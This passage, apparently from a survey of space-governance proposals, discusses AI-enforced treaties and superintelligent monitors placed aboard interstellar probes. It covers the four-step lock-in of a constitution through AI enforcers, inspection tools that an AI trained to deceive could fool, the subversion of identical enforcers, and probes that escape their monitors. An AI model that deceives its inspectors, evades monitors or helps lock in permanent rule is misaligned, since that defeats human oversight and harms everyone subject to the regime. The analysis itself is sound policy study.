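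A division of space might be unjust even if everyone obeyed it, and it could last as long as the stars. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to letting people sell their shares of space, because the rich could buy up other people's galaxies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control. If people expect their wealth at one moment to fix their position forever, they also have a strong reason to take reckless risks beforehand.

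One of the essay's two remedies is to forbid any sale of the shares. The other is to allocate only the first 1,000 light years now and leave each later shell of the same thickness to a future competition or civic process. One reader pointed out that people could win the later rounds by copying themselves, and the author suggested counting all of a person's copies as one person. A bigger difficulty is that somebody would have to keep the settlers of the first shell from moving into the second.

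Another critic worries that a deal guaranteeing an autocracy its share of the universe would commit the other parties to not interfering with whatever it did to the people there. Those people might vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

### Delay and limits on racing

A ban on all fast probes would be easier to check than an agreement dividing up the stars, since any launch would break it. By Ord's figures, humanity would also lose very little territory by waiting. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that the longer humanity waits, the better. Forethought wants a shorter delay, to give people time to reflect on the rules and perhaps to let technology approach its limits, which would make it clearer what the rules had to prevent.

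A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested using the time for trials. Everyone's resources would increase tenfold, people would see what went wrong, and then the process would repeat, reaching full shares of a Dyson swarm after about seven steps. Mistakes would show up while everyone was still close enough to correct them, although a trial around one star could not reveal problems that arise only across light years.

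A faction that is losing its lead has a reason to refuse any delay. Agreeing first on how to divide the stars would remove that reason, provided the weaker party trusted the stronger one to honour the agreement later.

Factions could also let the race go ahead but limit speed. But a faction would gain a lot from a small violation. Raising a probe's speed from 0.5c to 0.51c takes about 5% more energy, and over 200 light years it gets the probe there almost eight years earlier. Inspectors would have to measure speeds very precisely and make sure no probe could accelerate again once it was out of sight.

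The stricter a limit on spending is, the more a faction can gain by cheating. The contest model described earlier, in which two factions each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one, can be extended to illustrate this. Without a limit, each spends 0.25 of a galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they agree to spend only 0.01, each ends up with 0.99. But a faction that secretly spends 0.09 while the other keeps to the limit wins 90% of the new galaxy and ends up with 1.31. With a looser limit of 0.1, honest factions end up with 0.90 and a cheat can get at most about 0.97. Where inspection is poor, the looser limit may be the one that lasts, even though it wastes more.

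### Treaties that AI systems enforce

In a treaty between countries, each side worries that the other's government will change its mind. AI might make promises more durable. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to describe how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
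2. It gives that system the power to enforce the constitution, for example by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original and uses it to check that the working copies have not changed their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

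Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would need to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot on both sides was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. He expects both sides to want some treaties of this kind, because war and economic conflict would leave them worse off. He does not think the treaties have to last forever.

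The word "every" makes this demanding, because one hidden system with a launcher could send the secret probe of the worked example, and inspecting a rival's declared systems does not rule out hidden ones. A faction would also need inspection tools it could trust against an AI trained to deceive them. The treaty would be more credible if its enforcers also watched factories, energy stores and large computers, because a hidden system would then have trouble getting what it needed. But if both sides ran identical enforcers, anyone who learned to subvert one could subvert them all.

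### A monitor on every probe

An enforcer based in the solar system cannot police a settlement at Proxima, so the supplement to *AI 2040* suggests putting one aboard every probe that leaves. Forethought develops the idea. Each enforcer would be a superintelligent monitor called a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. It would stay stronger than anyone else in the new settlement, and might have to watch industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligent systems to do so.

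The monitor would let a probe leave the settlement only if it carried a copy of the monitor and obeyed the rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop the inhabitants from seizing other people's stars, creating suffering on an enormous scale or building anything that could destroy the galaxy. Otherwise they could live as they liked.

Monitors could also make bargains possible. If someone in Andromeda promises to run a certain kind of computation in exchange for a favour in our galaxy, the other party may wait millions of years to learn that it was cheated. A monitor at each end could check and enforce the promise on the spot.

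Before departure, the factions would have to agree on the monitor's rules, inspect its design, and check that the version aboard each probe matched the design they had inspected. This would be a large task, but everything would still be within reach. After departure, the system would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one.

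Using one design everywhere would expose every settlement to the same bug. Using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. For example, if a design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, a single design gives a 1% chance that all the settlements fail together. A hundred independent designs, each guarding a hundredth of the settlements, give a 63% chance that at least one group fails. The single design is better if one rogue settlement can destroy everyone, and the hundred are better if the damage stays local. A third option would be to put three different designs in every settlement and let any two overrule the other. The chance that at least two have a flaw is about 0.03%, if their flaws really are independent. (These figures are illustrative.)

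A probe that left without a monitor might outrun or overpower any monitor sent after it. If the rogue settlers can only claim territory, their advantage ends when they reach stars that already have owners, but if they can trigger something like vacuum decay, a single escaped probe could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether the cure is worse than the race

Control strong enough to stop every faction from racing could also impose anything else. A dictator who won the contest on Earth could follow the four steps above as easily as a democracy could. MacAskill imagines Stalin making copies of himself to fill the government, the police and the army. Such a ruler would not die and could design a population that wanted the regime to continue, so neither death nor revolt, which have ended most tyrannies, would end this one. If monitors had carried the regime to every star, no free society would survive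 elsewhere to challenge it.

Well-meaning people could do similar damage by mistake. A code that banned too much could stop moral and scientific progress everywhere, and one that banned too little would invite people to find ways around it. If the code were easy to revise, the wrong people might revise it. Forethought says it would probably oppose monitors without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code, and thinks no present government should have this power.

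Hanson doubts that authorities would stop at a narrow code. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that governance has kept growing in scale, from forager bands to today's global norms, and that a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. That government might limit capitalist competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten all these policies and the status of those in charge, so the government would be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable limit.

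Hanson expects such a ban to be hard to maintain, since a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo every earlier success. A reader of his post noted that thousands of people a year get out of North Korea despite the world's strictest limits on emigration, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. A spacecraft would be easier to detect than a person crossing a river, because it needs a launcher and a great deal of energy, but the surveillance would still have to be very thorough.

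Stone starts from the opposite fear, that some independent settlement will eventually cause a catastrophe that spreads across the galaxy. In the sequel to his essay, he argues that such a catastrophe becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and likely to diverge, so a plan needs to remove only one of these conditions. He rejects staying in the solar system because it gives up nearly everything the future could contain.

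Stone considers limiting power by capping how many stars anyone may own, while allowing a single enforcer to own more. The enforcer could easily defeat anyone who broke the rule, but several owners might pool their resources, and the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself. If the settlements policed each other instead, a few of them could agree to ignore the cap. Divergence would be less of a problem if the same AI ran every settlement and received updates from a centre, but the centre would be a single point of failure. To limit the number of independent actors, machines could harvest distant stars where nobody lives, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Stone chooses none of these plans, partly to avoid helping to lock one in, and admits that an enforcer who watches everyone's communications is in deep tension with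 free will.

Hanson and Stone disagree mainly about which failure is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncontrolled race has a 30% chance of wasting nearly everything, and that a system of control would prevent the waste but might become a worthless permanent tyranny. The system is worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below 30%. If the tyranny would be as bad as a good future is good, rather than merely worthless, that chance has to be below 15%. Nobody can estimate either probability well. The calculation also leaves out the tyrannies that could arise without a system of control, where a cruel faction could rule its own stars for as long as it could defend them.

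Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies to Deudney that suitable institutions could lower the risks of both interplanetary war and totalitarian rule. As a safeguard, monitors could accept changes that everyone had voted for, at least while messages could still reach them. They could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had permanently separated the galaxies, since a disaster in one could then no longer spread to the others. That would end the surveillance but leave nobody to prevent cruelty inside each galaxy.

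Rules could also expire unless the parties renewed them. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends this for major new institutions and cites Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join because the terms were temporary. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that.

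An expiry date on interim rules would not recall interstellar probes that left while the rules were in force. The safest interim rules would therefore keep fast probes at home until the parties had agreed on permanent rules. The parties would then need a deadline that none of them could profit from missing, or the temporary delay could turn into the ban that Hanson predicts.
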